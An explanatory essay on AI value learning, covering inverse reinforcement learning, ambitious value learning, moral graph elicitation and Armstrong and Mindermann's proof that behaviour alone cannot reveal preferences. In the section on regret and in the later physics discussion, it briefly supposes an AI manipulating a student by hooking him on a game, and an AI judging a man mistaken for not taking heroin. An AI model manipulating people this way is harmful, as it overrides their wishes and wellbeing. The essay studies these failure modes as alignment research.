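# Moral graph elicitation and the problem of ambitious value learning

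## Two approaches to learning what people value

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people would want. In the part of it called value learning, a machine has to work out what people care about from evidence about them, because nobody has managed to write it down as a rule. That evidence has usually been people's behaviour. Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), relies on conversation. A chatbot interviews people about hard choices, and the participants then judge which of the resulting values are wiser. Whether this revives the behaviour-based project or bypasses it depends on what that project set out to do and where it stalled.

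### Inferring what a driver wants

If a driver could take the motorway to work but on most mornings takes a slower road along a river, anyone who knew this would guess that she likes the river. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this kind of guess by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

The driver's policy describes what she does in every situation, including in fog, after a late start, or with a passenger. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is for her. On a clear morning, the river road might get a 2 and the motorway a 1. Her planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy, with all its biases. It includes how she weighs ten minutes now against a calmer day, what she misremembers about the traffic, and how much she chooses out of habit. An observer sees some of her policy, but not her planner or reward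 function.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The word "optimal" settles the planner by assumption: the driver does whatever earns her the most reward. In the standard mathematics, which Rawat and Rust (2026) survey in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, "the most reward" means the largest expected value of

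r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where r is the reward function, sₜ the situation at step t, aₜ the action she takes there, and β a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A driver who loses ten minutes today trying out a new bridge can therefore still count as optimal, if the bridge is likely enough to save her time later.

Engineers want to infer the reward function from behaviour because they cannot write one for most tasks. Writing one is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but no such table exists for cleaning a kitchen. Copying the behaviour avoids the need for a reward function, but gives little guidance in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The largest published application of inferring rewards that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They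 recovered how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Real people do not always take the best option, so many methods assume a noisy planner, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If nothing later depends on the choice of road, a driver who values the river road at 2 and the other road at 1 takes the river road with probability e²/(e² + e¹), about 73%. An observer who sees the driver take the river road on 73 mornings out of 100 can use the same formula to infer that the driver values it about 1 more than the other road. Under the noisy-planner assumption, the choices on the other 27 mornings count as mistakes, though they may not have been.

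The inferred values depend heavily on that choice of planner, as recent papers acknowledge. Traditional methods assume a known map from reward functions to behaviour, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out, and without the correct map the inference is underdetermined. The paper's remedy is to collect behaviour on tasks where the rewards are already known. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still describes inverse reinforcement learning as underspecified. More generally, a 2018 impossibility result shows that no amount of observed behaviour can determine a person's values without an added premise about what counts as rational or valuable.

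### When the person knows that a machine is learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaving as if nobody were watching, as the driver above does, is a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot shows it little about where the spare beans are or what to do when the pot is left on the heat. The paper recasts the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so both have a reason to cooperate in teaching it to the robot.

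Their example is an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so paperclips are worth very slightly more. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no lean either way and takes this for ordinary optimal behaviour infers a strong preference for paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total worth of about 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth slightly less on its own, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

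Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning thus lets people communicate on purpose, which brings it closer to an interview, but it still makes the strong assumption that the human knows the reward function from the start. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the requirement that the human act rationally, but does so by exploiting the human's full information. Klingefjord and colleagues instead assume that people come to understand what matters to them over time, and may do so during the interview itself.

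### The ambitious project

Google's route model needs to be right only about routes, but ambitious value learning aims for a representation of human values good enough for a far more capable system to optimise safely. Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) opens *Value Learning* (2018), a sequence of posts by Shah and other alignment researchers. Shah describes the idea as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise. (A utility function scores how things go overall; Shah treats it as interchangeable with a reward function as long as both can depend on the whole history.) Imitation can at best match human performance, whereas ambitious value learning is meant to produce a system that does better by people than they could do by themselves, so what it learns must stay accurate under much stronger optimisation than any person applies.

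Narrow value learning, which Paul Christiano contrasted with ambitious value learning, has a more modest goal. The system learns the subgoals and instrumental values a person is pursuing in a particular domain, such as getting to work by nine without paying a toll, and helps with those. It doesn't have to learn what the person's life, or the city, should ultimately look like.

For the ambitious version, Shah assumes that the system has unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could even place a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and record the response. These assumptions set aside several practical worries, such as that a system might act on its estimate before the estimate has settled. The remaining question is whether any such procedure could, even in principle, define the behaviour that people would want.

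One commenter on the post doubted that the thought experiment was coherent, since a person with different memories might be a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the whole framework is doomed, including every other scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility. A possible fix is to start from the person as they are now and add only new experiences, but their values may still depend on which arguments they hear first.

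In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, his contribution to the sequence, Christiano assumes the same advantages but finds a different obstacle. Suppose a researcher has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano thought this supposedly easy problem was wide open.

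He reasons that more accurate models are better for predicting a person, and that a perfect model reproduces the person exactly, errors included. But a system meant to improve on human decisions has to depart from the table somewhere, and it needs a model of human mistakes to determine where. For the driver, such a model would have to settle whether the river road is a pleasure to protect or a habit she would be glad to drop. Adding rows to the table would not show which choices are mistakes, so accuracy cannot be the standard for choosing between mistake models. Daniel Filan summarized the point in a 2020 interview with Shah on his podcast AXRP: to figure out what people are trying to do, one has to figure out how they are trying to do it.

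Simple models of human error work in small domains. For driving from one place to another, it is accurate enough to treat people's choices as the best choice plus random noise. Christiano doubted that this would work for designing a city or running a company, because human decisions come from a messy mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and nobody wants the inference to conclude that people value "reproductive success." He did not claim to have proved the task impossible. He thought cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but was more likely to show that the question had never been well defined.

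By about 2018 these difficulties had led many alignment researchers to other aims. Garriga Alonso (2019), introducing a Cambridge reading group on *Ambitious Value Learning*, already called it the "traditional" agenda. Part of the reason was the risk of error. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (Shah, 2018) argues that people are complicated enough that any specific model of their mistakes will be wrong, and that value learning is especially sensitive to such errors. The case for attempting the project had also weakened. It assumed that a superintelligent system must behave as a maximiser of some utility function, so its designers would only have to choose the right function. Shah countered that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so one can infer little from this about what designers will build. They could instead aim for systems that accept correction, follow human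 norms, or learn values only narrowly.

Shah's survey nevertheless left open the possibility of finding a broad utility function that would be safe to optimise, either by adding assumptions or by avoiding the formalism.

### Moral graph elicitation, and four tests

Klingefjord and colleagues, who came to the subject from language models, argue that training a model to do whatever its operator intends is not enough, because an operator under competitive pressure can intend things that damage everyone else. They therefore want a process that collects values from a population and reconciles them. In their trial, a representative sample of 500 Americans each picked one of three contentious questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as how a parent should handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they attend to when choosing in such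 cases, and condensed the answers into a values card, a titled short list that the participant could edit. Participants then read generated stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and gave a wisdom judgement on whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed for a given context, an arrow joined the less wise card to the wiser one. The cards and arrows form the moral graph, which in the trial had 85 values and 100 arrows.

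Four tests can help to judge whether moral graph elicitation revives ambitious value learning or sidesteps it. They were made for this comparison and don't come from Shah or from Klingefjord and colleagues, and a reader could reasonably choose different ones.

1. Does the method share the aim, a target safe for a far more capable system to optimise?
2. Does it use the same evidence, namely behaviour?
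3. Does it produce the same output, a utility function?
4. Does it state its normative assumptions, the premises about what counts as rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply?

In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues want their target to be "robust", meaning that a resourceful outside party would find it hard to influence, and "scalable", meaning that the values get wiser as more people take part. Neither property shows that a far more capable system could optimise the target safely, although the terms may suggest it. They do hope to see the most powerful models aligned in some way like this.

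One project learns from observing people and the other from interviewing them, but both kinds of evidence can count as behaviour. Shah includes what people say as well as what they do, and his introduction to Christiano's post explicitly allows a system to question its user. On that broad reading, an interview transcript records part of a person's policy. The interviews fall outside the older framework only if people's testimony has an authority that their other behaviour lacks.

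A graph of cards differs from a utility function in that it does not assign numbers to outcomes. It also records changes in what people value as learning, whereas in Shah's framework such changes were a threat. The two approaches are closer than these differences suggest, because Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as a data structure that can be turned into an objective function for training a model. They leave the training algorithm to future work. Christiano would have accepted any reasonable representation of what a person wants.

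Inverse reinforcement learning in its plain form does rather well on assumptions. Its premise that people act optimally is false, but it is explicit, so critics can challenge it. Moral graph elicitation has more places for a premise to enter. Its designers decided that a value must be more than a means to something else, wrote the prompts that steer the interviews, and had GPT-4 write each story so that the change of values would seem a plausible gain in wisdom. They disclose all three choices, but disclosing a design choice is not the same as stating the premise about value behind it or giving evidence that the premise is true.

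## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explained why a method that learns values from behaviour needs normative assumptions. They prove part of their case and argue the rest informally, and one small example is enough to follow both parts.

Each evening a student can study or scroll on his phone, and he always scrolls. He may prefer scrolling, or he may wish he were studying but lack the willpower, in which case a helpful AI system might offer to lock the phone away. Watching him for another hundred evenings won't show which is true, because he would scroll every evening in either case.

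### Any values fit any behaviour

As in Christiano's version of the problem, the AI already knows the student's whole policy π and how the world responds to every action, so it would learn nothing from further observation. It only has to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R, whose scores here lie between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the student's behaviour if p(R) = π, that is, if the planner turns that reward function into his policy. Any compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy.

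Theorem 1 in the paper is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. If π is "scroll", for example, this planner returns "scroll" whether the reward function rewards studying or scrolling. The converse half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π from some reward function has a compatible reward function, by definition. So behaviour places no restriction on R and very little on p.

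Probabilities don't help by themselves. To update on the student's behaviour, an AI needs to know how likely that behaviour would be under each reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term, P(p), is the probability of each planner before any observation. The probability that a student who values studying will scroll every night depends on how common weak-willed students are, and the left-hand side can't be calculated until someone specifies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

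Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning was ambiguous, but the known ambiguities were less serious. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes neither the best choices nor the ranking of outcomes. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has seen an optimal agent act in enough different environments. Theorem 1 allows for agents that may not be optimal, and the resulting ambiguity can remain however many environments the observer sees.

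### The cost of guessing wrong

An AI that can't identify the reward function might still hope to find a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. How badly a policy does is its regret, the gap between the best achievable value and the value it achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here V(π, R) is the total reward that R assigns to following π, and V*(R) is the highest total any policy could get. If the evenings are independent, the regret for one evening is the score of the better option minus the score of the option taken.

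Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that the hope fails. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of M, the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. To see why, let R be a reward function under which some policy has regret M. The closer a policy comes to the best possible score under R, the closer it comes to the worst possible score under −R, which reverses the sign of every score. Its regrets under R and −R therefore add up to at least M, so one of them must be at least M/2.

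For the student, M is 2, since one option could be worth 1 and the other −1. An AI that makes him study every night risks a regret of 2 if he hates studying and loves scrolling. Leaving him on his phone risks the same regret if he loves studying and hates scrolling. If the AI flips a coin each evening, the average regret is at worst 1, half the maximum, and no other policy has a lower worst case.

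The split between planner and reward also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI could hook the student on an undemanding game and then supply the game without limit. His policy already specifies that he would play once hooked. An observer can say that he is rational and his tastes now include the game, or that his tastes haven't changed and the AI has overridden his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that an AI which gives the first description even a small probability may find the manipulation worthwhile, because it can choose a craving that is very easy to satisfy.

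### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Machine learning has many results like Theorem 1, called No Free Lunch theorems, and they usually cause little trouble in practice. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number, but a learner that favours short rules predicts 10, and such predictions tend to be right. We might hope that a preference for simplicity would also rule out a planner that outputs scrolling for every possible reward function.

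To test the hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in its program. Armstrong and Mindermann then build three compatible pairs directly from the policy, which they call degenerate because none contains any insight into the person.

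The indifferent planner with zero reward describes a student who cares about nothing and scrolls anyway. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the student does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, he is perfectly rational and scrolls because he wants to. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and is paired with the negative of that reward function, which gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. Under this pair, he tries to do the worst thing available and succeeds.

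Most people would instead explain his scrolling as weakness of will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying is worth 1 to him and scrolling 0.3, but his planner makes him scroll unless studying is worth over 1 more than scrolling. The gap is 0.7, so he scrolls. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives a fifth pair that produces the same behaviour. For any planner p, the planner −p responds to a reward function as p would respond to its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R).

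| Pair | Planner | Study | Scroll | Regret per evening | What an AI maximising this reward would want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | Scroll, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Take the higher score | 0 | 1 | 0 | Scrolling |
| Anti-greedy | Take the lower score | 0 | −1 | 1 | Anything except scrolling |
| Reasonable | Scroll unless studying scores over 1 higher | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Studying |
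| Reasonable, reversed | Scroll unless scrolling scores over 1 higher | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | Scrolling |

(A footnote in the paper gives the anti-greedy pair's regret as −1 a step. By the paper's own definition regret is never negative, so it should be 1.)

All five rows predict the same evening behaviour. The anti-greedy row happens to recommend studying, but for no good reason. If the student could also throw his phone in a river, that option would get the same score as studying, 0.

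Proposition 7 bounds the description length of the degenerate pairs. Running the planner of the simplest compatible pair on its reward function yields the policy π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, one line appends a reward of zero, and another loops over the actions to find the highest score. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if such conversions never lengthen the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. In a c-reasonable language, the shortest description of each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

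Proposition 8 applies the same reasoning to the reversed pair, (−p, −R). Reversing both signs takes very little code, and reversing them again restores the original, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. A learner that selects only for fit and simplicity therefore has almost no basis for choosing between a person who pursues good things imperfectly and one who pursues bad things with the opposite imperfections.

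Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either, according to the paper's first appendix. Penalising long running times doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, the argument also assumes that planners can read a reward function's source code, and the proof is only a sketch. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, since no reward function is simpler than zero, while requiring a simple planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but one could get around this by, for example, using the indifferent pair on weekdays and the greedy pair at weekends.

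### What is proved and what is argued

Theorem 1 and the regret bound have been proved, as have Propositions 7 and 8 for any c-reasonable language. The propositions matter only if c is small, which no theorem guarantees. A perverse language could encode the reasonable pair as the single character "0" and give every other pair an enormously long description. Switching languages changes the length of a description by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question. The best evidence for a small c is that the conversions are short in ordinary programming languages.

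Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would steer a learner away from it. They could hardly prove this, because a proof would require a formal definition of "reasonable", and anyone who had one would already have solved most of the original problem.

Their main argument for this is that human bias is very detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition must give the size of this anchoring effect for each person and each product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail also shows up in regret. The indifferent and greedy pairs have a regret of 0 in every situation, and the anti-greedy pair has the same constant regret everywhere, but a reasonable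 pair has to give the correct regret for exam week, for a dull Tuesday, and for evenings when the phone is in another room.

They also argue that the detail isn't already in the policy. In the toy example, "always scroll" doesn't contain the scores 1 and 0.3, and the weak-willed planner's threshold could be anything from 0.7 upwards without changing what the student does on any evening. For real people, they cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which subjects disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's assessments of their own rationality also shift. If judgements of rationality depend on who makes them and when, a decomposition contains information about the judge as well as the student.

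Finally, they note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one. They call this indicative, but it is the weakest of their reasons, because the same would be true if a simple algorithm existed that nobody had thought of yet.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong later restated the case more briefly. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so the extra information has to come from normative assumptions.

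### The reviewers' doubts

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and its three reviewers disagreed. One praised its quality, originality and significance almost without reservation. Another found it "very high level" and short of facts, objecting that no human performs any task in it and that the ambiguity of rewards was already familiar. That reviewer added that existing techniques perform well enough even though they don't recover the true reward. This is a fair defence of using those techniques for route planning, but not for ambitious value learning.

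In the most technical review, the reviewer said that the regret bound was simply the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, who had studied an AI that sees a corrupted version of its reward. A planner corrupts a reward function in much the same way when turning it into behaviour. After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer still saw little novelty in the bound and advised emphasising simplicity.

The same reviewer also objected that the submitted draft derived its complexity result from a strong assumption, that human biases are complex even given the policy, without justifying it. The reviewer added that being among the simplest pairs is not impressive if the constant is large, because the number of pairs that qualify grows exponentially with the constant. The same concern applies to c in the later version. If c were 20 bits, a degenerate pair could have about a millionth of the simplest pair's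 prior weight and still count as among the simplest. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that the assumption about biases was plausible and raised the score, but the later version gives no upper bound on the constant.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the reasoning, if it worked, would also undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe as laws applied to initial conditions, much as behaviour can be explained as a planner applied to a reward function. Physics also has degenerate explanations. One starts with an empty void and a law that the whole of history then happens, while another puts the whole of history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Hardly anyone concludes from this that a preference for simplicity can't lead to the laws of physics.

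Kokotajlo argued that the conjecture about complexity lacks support. Perhaps the reasonable pair is the shortest way of generating the policy. A real student's policy covers much more than scrolling. He might pay for an app that blocks his phone, complain to friends about wasted evenings, and study happily in a library with no signal. "Wants to study, weak-willed" might be the shortest program that produces all of this. The degenerate pairs have to contain the policy, so they would then contain that program too and be slightly longer. Kokotajlo pointed out that showing a reasonable pair is very complex doesn't rule this out, because the policy might be just as complex. The fact that the pair contains more information than the policy doesn't rule it out either, since every way of generating something contains information that the thing itself lacks.

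Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and a second file unpacks into the same picture plus an extra one that is intricate and largely independent of the first, the second file has to be larger. The policy is the shared picture, and the facts about bias are the extra one. Kokotajlo replied that the analogy assumes this independence, which was the point in dispute. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to compute the biases from the policy, but he wanted to see it, and he took the failure to find one as evidence that none exists.

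The exchange did not settle the conjecture. Kokotajlo himself suspected that simplicity would be insufficient, and objected only to the reasons given. His objection does not affect Propositions 7 and 8. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its reversal would be at most c bits longer, so an AI that weighs explanations by simplicity would still give the reversed values some weight, and quite a lot if c is small.

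Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different worlds once an AI maximises them. Armstrong contrasts this with physics in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. No observation could favour general relativity over a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, but an engineer could use either theory and get the same bridge. A commenter on the post suggested that an AI might decide that a man drinks coffee by mistake and would rather be free of it. With a different model of human error, it might decide that he is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since after trying it he would behave like someone who wanted more.

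Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, which requires the right laws and not just the right record of events. That is true, but some further experiment can usually distinguish between different laws, and in the 2018 setting the observer can already run every possible experiment on the student. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and denies that having a certain preference is a fact about the world at all. He calls it an interpretation that feels like a fact because people instinctively read one another in similar ways. The theorems don't require this view. Someone can believe there is a truth about what the student wants and still accept that his policy alone does not reveal it.

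### Later results on identifiability

Since 2018, researchers have mostly studied narrower versions of the question, in which the planner is known or comes from a short list. Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem for a noisily rational expert: however rich the data, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "shaping" term. In Rawat and Rust's notation, every reward function of the form

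r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r, where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, β discounts the future, and h is any function that scores situations. The extra terms pay the student for arriving somewhere and charge him for having been there, and over time they cancel. They stop cancelling if the world changes, so two reward functions that agree about everything he does now can disagree about what he would do in a new town.

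One member of this family closely resembles the greedy pair. If the reward for each action is the natural logarithm of how often the person takes it, the noisy planner reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. A student who scrolls on nine evenings out of ten and studies on the other would get a reward of −0.11 for scrolling and −2.30 for studying. These rewards only restate how often he does each.

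Economists and engineers add assumptions so that they can infer rewards from behaviour. They may fix the reward of one action in every situation, which Rawat and Rust describe as "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong figure still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can fail to predict behaviour under new conditions. Observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies its reward up to a constant, but only if the observer already knows the agent's planner. Sometimes the assumption is harmless. Researchers studying professional tennis assumed that a server wants to win the game, and could then work out what the server believed about different serves, but there is no similarly obvious assumption to make about what the student wants.

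If the assumed planner is wrong, the result is usually wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard planner can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises their findings: the common noisy planner leads to the right optimal behaviour only for people who take the best action more often than any other. This excludes the weak-willed student, who never takes the best action. The same paper reports that Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that, in settings with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), when the decision model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's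 own, so the user can't tell from the output that anything is wrong.

The most direct recent descendant of the 2018 argument comes from Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*. Their user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. A biased user misperceives some of them, registering a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to this user to succeed with probability

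ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose studying leaves the student satisfied 80% of the time and scrolling 30%, but he perceives his satisfaction very inaccurately, with u = 0.2 and v = 0.8. Studying then seems to satisfy him 32% of the time and scrolling 62%. Biechy and colleagues prove that, over any length of time, his choices have the same probabilities as those of a student who perceives his satisfaction accurately and whose true rates are 32% and 62%. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess at random which student it is watching. The proof assumes that both students start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, so it is less general than Theorem 1. But both students are quite ordinary people, and the proof doesn't need anything as strange as an anti-greedy planner.

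### Supplying what behaviour leaves out

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer who may interfere can sometimes do better. Suppose the user has confirmation bias and discounts failures of an option he already believes in. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it, and the paper gives a formula for how many failures are needed to tell them apart with a chosen error rate. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on belief. When v is 0, for instance, even the biased user recognises every failure, so forced failures don't distinguish the two users. Whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias remains open.

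This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including those where failure is forced. The test works because the observer has to consider only two kinds of user and knows how each learns. If the observer had to consider every conceivable planner, persistence through failure would again fit any values.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar trade for language models. When a model contributes little to a shared pot in an economic game, it may care little about the others, plan only one step ahead, or discount later benefits. The method can estimate all of these together, and report a range of answers, because the researchers assumed a particular choice rule and a prior over its settings. The agent's beliefs are another unknown. *The Limits of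 Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly determines an agent's beliefs about how the world works, which limits predictions about what the agent will do when conditions change.

Supervised reward inference learns from examples of behaviour with known rewards, so it doesn't need a model of human error. It performs well on robotics tasks even when the demonstrations are poor, as long as people behave the same way in training and in use. Researchers know the reward for a robot arm because they set the task, but to label the student's evenings, someone would already have to know whether he would rather be studying.

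Another option is to examine a person's internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect him to because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell which she has from her algorithm, if one part computed odds from the cards and another read Bob's manner. But the observer would already have to know what each part represented, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

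People nevertheless often agree about one another's wishes and weaknesses. Most of the student's friends would say that he wants to pass his exams but can't put the phone down. Theorem 1 applies to the friends as much as to any machine, so they can't have inferred this from his behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hoped that a small set of such assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data, and left finding that set to later work.

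## Whether asking people escapes the result

The student's friends could ask him what he wants instead of guessing, and he might say, "Learning matters more to me than scrolling." His answer seems to supply the information missing from how he spends his evenings. Some of the literature makes asking look like a way around the 2018 result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for example, compares demonstrations with interactive feedback and lists the result among the drawbacks of demonstrations. If the result applied only to demonstrations, it wouldn't affect a method based on interviews.

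The strongest objection is that answering a question is also behaviour.

### What an answer adds

A policy covers every situation, and being asked a question is a situation. The observer in the 2018 paper therefore knows what the student would say before anyone asks him. The toy example left this out, but it is easy to put back. His policy now has two lines:

- In the evening, scroll.
- When someone asks which matters more, answer "learning".

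The reward function now has to score answers as well as evenings. Theorem 1 holds for every policy and every reward function, so it holds for these. A planner can ignore its input and return the two lines for any scores, including scores under which he loathes studying. This applies the theorem to an invented case and is not a published result, but a commenter on Armstrong's post *Figuring out what Alice wants* made the general point that any data about a person's mistakes is probably part of their full policy, which the observer already has.

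A planner that ignores its input is a strange account of anyone, but more ordinary accounts also fit.

| The student is | Study | Scroll | How he spends the evening | How he answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-willed and candid | 1 | 0.3 | Scrolls unless studying scores over 1 higher | Names the option that scores higher |
| Keen to impress | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher score | Takes the higher score, which is 1 for saying "learning" and 0 for saying "scrolling" |
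| Wrong about himself | 0.3 | 1 | Takes the higher score | Repeats what his parents taught him, whatever the scores |
| Perverse | −1 | −0.3 | Scrolls unless scrolling scores over 1 higher | Names the option that scores lower |

The student who is keen to impress is the greedy pair for the enlarged policy, since he gets a reward of 1 for whatever he does. That pair looked like a mathematical trick when the policy covered only evenings, but now it describes a common kind of person, one who enjoys both his phone and sounding serious. The perverse student is the candid one with both signs reversed, so by Proposition 8 his description is at most c bits longer.

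Asking the student whether he really meant it adds a third line to the policy, and a matching line can be added to each account. As Armstrong noted in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, observing behaviour never changes the relative probability of sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour.

Assuming that the student is sincere and competent would leave only the candid one. Sincerity means that he says what he believes about his own values, which rules out the student who is keen to impress and the perverse one. Competence means that those beliefs are true, which rules out the student who is wrong about himself. Even with both assumptions, his answer gives only the order of the two options. If studying is worth 1, scrolling might be worth 0.3 or 0.99, and how often an AI should lock his phone away depends on which is correct.

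The assumptions can be probabilistic. Suppose that 90% of students who value learning more would say so, and that 30% of those who value scrolling more would also say "learning". If a student answers "learning", the odds that he values learning more then triple. If his tutor asks, the figures might be 98% and 93%, and the same answer would hardly change the odds. But nobody can get these percentages from behaviour alone, because that would require sorting the students by what they really value.

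### Self-description as an assumption

An interview method can assume that a person's considered description of what matters to them is evidence of what they value. This is a natural candidate for the small set of normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find. It is short, it can't be learned from observation, and it favours some decompositions over others that predict the same behaviour. On this view, an interview method doesn't need to refute Theorem 1, because it adopts the kind of assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary. Klingefjord and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper, so this defence is a reconstruction.

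Armstrong questioned the crudest form of this assumption in *Normative assumptions*, where he asked why researchers shouldn't learn about human values by asking humans. He answered that people lie, mislead and have biases. He didn't think training a system on a database of statements that people have labelled as true or false would fix this, because it is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". If the labellers are different people from the speakers, the system uses one group's biases to judge another's. He thought a definition of human values built from many such statements would be of some use, but would probably fail hideously in unusual cases.

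He had already tried a narrower assumption, that people's expressions of regret are accurate. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and would say they were happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. The assumption implies that they value the sword more, but not that they are rational. They could be completely anti-rational, and tell the truth only because they wanted to lie and failed. An assumption about what people say can therefore establish which gift they prefer without establishing their planner, and an observer who assumes the wrong planner will misread whatever they do next.

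Section 6.2 of the 2018 paper contains a more direct objection to relying on self-description. People assess their own values differently depending on trivial details such as the order of the questions, and they are partly blind to their own biases. Judgements of rationality also vary with culture and personal history, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that nobody can "simply" use a person's own assessment of their rationality.

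The word "simply", which they put in quotation marks, limits the claim. Self-assessment can't remove the need for other assumptions, but it could still be one source of evidence among several.

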